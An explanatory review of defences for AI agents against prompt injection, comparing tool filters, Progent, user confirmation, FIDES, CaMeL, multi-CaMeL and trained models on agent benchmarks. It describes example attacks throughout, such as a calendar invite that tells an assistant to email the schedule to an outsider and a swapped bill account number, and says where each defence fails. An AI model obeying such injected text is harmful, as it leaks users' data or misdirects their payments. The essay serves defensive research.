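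Restricting an agent's tool calls doesn't help against some attacks. An injection can make the agent give a false summary or recommend a bad product without making any tool call, and the user may act on what it says.

The third premise is true, but the runtime needs a rule for which calls to refuse. Since misuse can look just like normal use, a rule strict enough to stop a payment to the wrong account may also stop one to the right account. The main objection to these defences is therefore that they make agents less useful.

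### Limiting tools and destinations

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can use the user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Suppose an outsider has sent the user a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to email the outsider the schedule too.

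One of AgentDojo's built-in defences, the tool filter, has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data. The runtime then switches off the rest. For this request, the assistant keeps the tools for reading the calendar and sending email, so it can no longer delete files but can still email the outsider.

Limiting where the agent can send messages would stop that email. The runtime might allow messages only to company addresses, though this would also block a schedule meant for a client. Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules, can be more precise because a language model can write the rules for each request. For this request, the rules might allow email only to John Doe.

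According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security firm, ran their own test on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written by hand to get around it did no better, at 2.6%. They tried only one such attack, and it was not optimised.

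Limits on tools work poorly when the user's task resembles the attack. Across 48 banking tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues found that none of AgentDojo's built-in defences fully prevented leaks. Attacks succeeded most often on tasks that involved extracting data or authorising something, which need many of the same steps as a leak.

### Asking the user

The runtime can also pause before sending the email and show the user the recipient and the text. A user who sees an unfamiliar address can refuse. This requires no rule about which addresses are acceptable, and it works even if the attack has fooled the model.

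Asking the user to confirm actions requires an attentive user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) add in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that attackers can also manipulate the user. Neither group supports its claim with measurements, but both claims seem plausible for an agent that asks for confirmation many times a day.

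Waiting for an answer also makes an agent less useful. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation and left the task unfinished. To compare defences, they had to tell the agents to complete everything without asking.

### Keeping private data and untrusted text apart

A data leak requires private data, text from the attacker and a way to send data out. A runtime can allow any two of these and block the third. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests one such policy, which lets the agent read any file but blocks email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered the model's context. The agent still completed a harmless task in all five trials.

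The same policy would probably block the email to John Doe, because the calendar is private, the invitation comes from an outsider, and the user wants the assistant to send an email. The runtime tracks only what the model has read, not which parts of it influenced the call, so it can't distinguish this email from a leak.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks data more closely. It gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. Text made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is untrusted. If $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ are the permitted readers of two pieces, the permitted readers of the combined text are:

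$$R(a \text{ and } b) = R(a) \cap R(b)$$

For example, the user and John Doe may both read the user's work meetings, but only the user may read a medical appointment. If a schedule contains both, only the user may read it, so the runtime would block any attempt to send it to John Doe.

FIDES also keeps untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses tool calls. The runtime stores the text in a variable, and the model can use the variable's name in a call without seeing the text. If the model needs a fact from the text, a second model with no tools reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format. The invitation could then go into the email to John Doe without influencing the choice of recipient.

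FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when given suitable policies. Without the policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every version of the agent that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself.

With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent, because hiding text made it slightly less capable. With the checks on, it completed 8% more than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The basic agent loses permission to act as soon as it reads untrusted text, while FIDES can often keep working.

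### Fixing the plan first

A stricter design has the model write the whole plan before anyone has read outside text. For the schedule, the plan could be a short program:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
text = reader_model("format this schedule", schedule)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

The reader model has no tools, so the invitation can't make it send a second email or change the recipient. The invitation can still make it write a false schedule, which the program will then send to John Doe.

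CaMeL, a 2025 system, combines this design with data-flow tracking. Its interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, then checks a security policy before each tool call. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections within its threat model succeeded. It also used almost three times as many tokens.

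The planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen. To test CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) first had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

### When agents give each other instructions

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database also contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

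The coordinating agent and the database agent both followed their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planning model read the injected instruction and planned an email to the outside address.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

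On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no security policies, so they measured only the protection from fixing the plan and separating instructions from data.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average but by less than one point for those two, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

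*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models. Its attacker rewrote the injections over six rounds, with feedback only on whether each one worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, a data-tracking system by some of the same researchers, reduced it by at most 7 points. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard, a detector that had blocked every fixed attack.

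These results come from AgentDojo, where planning ahead is unusually easy. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built AgentDyn, in which all 60 tasks require replanning and each includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

The table shows their results against a fixed attack. All the agents ran on GPT-4o except Meta-SecAlign, which is based on Llama 3.3 70B and is the only defence here that relies on training. DRIFT plans first but uses a model to judge departures from the plan.

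| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security here is worth little because the agent completed no tasks. The tool filter failed similarly because it switched off tools that seemed unnecessary at first but that the agent needed later. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools. DRIFT, which some of the researchers also developed, kept the agent more useful than the other runtime defences did, but the agent still lost over 40% of the tasks it could complete undefended.

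### Two attacks compared

The designs protect against quite different things. The table shows whether each design would stop two example attacks. In the first, a user asks a chat agent to summarise a web page, and text on the page tries to make the agent leak the conversation through an image address. In the second, a user asks a bank agent to pay the bill in a file where the attacker has replaced the account number with their own.

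| Design | Conversation leaked through an image address | Bill paid to the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off unneeded tools | Only if the runtime counts image fetches as a tool | No, because the task needs the payment tool |
| List of allowed destinations | Yes | Yes, but it also blocks new genuine payees |
| User confirmation | Only if the user sees the address before the fetch | Only if the user can recognise the right account |
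| No outbound actions after untrusted text | Yes, if image fetches count as actions | Yes, but genuine bills fail too |
| Fixed plan alone | Usually | No |
| Fixed plan with rules on the source of each value | Yes, if the rules cover displayed images | Yes, if the account must come from a trusted source |

A fixed plan usually stops the leak. When the user asks for a summary, the program gives the reader model only the web page, so the model could still write an image address into its summary but would have no private data to put there. But if the user asks the agent to compare the page with their CV, the program passes both to the reader model, and an image address in the displayed reply could leak the CV. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore require that an agent's output can't leak data through embedded links.

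If the user pastes the attack text into the chat, as the job applicant did, CaMeL's planning model reads it as the user's own request and may write the leak into the plan. Labels don't help much either, because FIDES assumes that user messages are trusted and public. A list of allowed destinations still works because it doesn't depend on where the text came from, so Mistral's simple fix covers this case, which CaMeL's more elaborate design can miss.

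The payment is harder to stop because the attacker doesn't need to change the plan. The program reads the file, extracts the account number and pays the bill, as the user asked. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a data-flow attack, and CaMeL relies on its security policies to prevent it. The researchers recorded no successful attacks against multi-CaMeL in their tests, even without such policies, so the benchmark's attacks apparently didn't exploit this weakness.

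A policy could require the account number to come from the user, roughly as ROPE does for sensitive values. But the genuine account number is in the file too, so the agent could no longer pay a new supplier by itself. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to pay saved accounts automatically and ask the user about new ones, although the user would need another way to check the number.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

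For some requests, an agent can't fix its plan in advance. If a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, it has to choose its actions based on the text it finds there. If outside text couldn't influence those choices, the agent couldn't do the task.

These tasks are also the easiest to attack. On undefended GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two kinds of more precise request. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. But on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, which presumably left the user's to-do items undone.

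For such tasks, the agent needs a model that can judge which instructions to follow, which is the strongest argument for relying on training. Meta-SecAlign was the only defence in the AgentDyn table that kept the agent as useful as undefended GPT-4o while greatly reducing successful attacks. This comparison makes Meta-SecAlign look somewhat better than it is, because the Llama model it was built on already had an attack success rate of only 11.9%, although that model also completed just 10% of the tasks. Newer models may need less runtime protection. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, though they warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed.

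Training still can't guarantee that the next attack will fail, and Meta-SecAlign did very badly against adaptive attacks. A developer can combine training with runtime checks, depending on what each tool call could do. An agent working through a to-do list might rely on its training when it reads pages and drafts replies, while the runtime blocks payments to new accounts and messages to unknown addresses until the user approves them.
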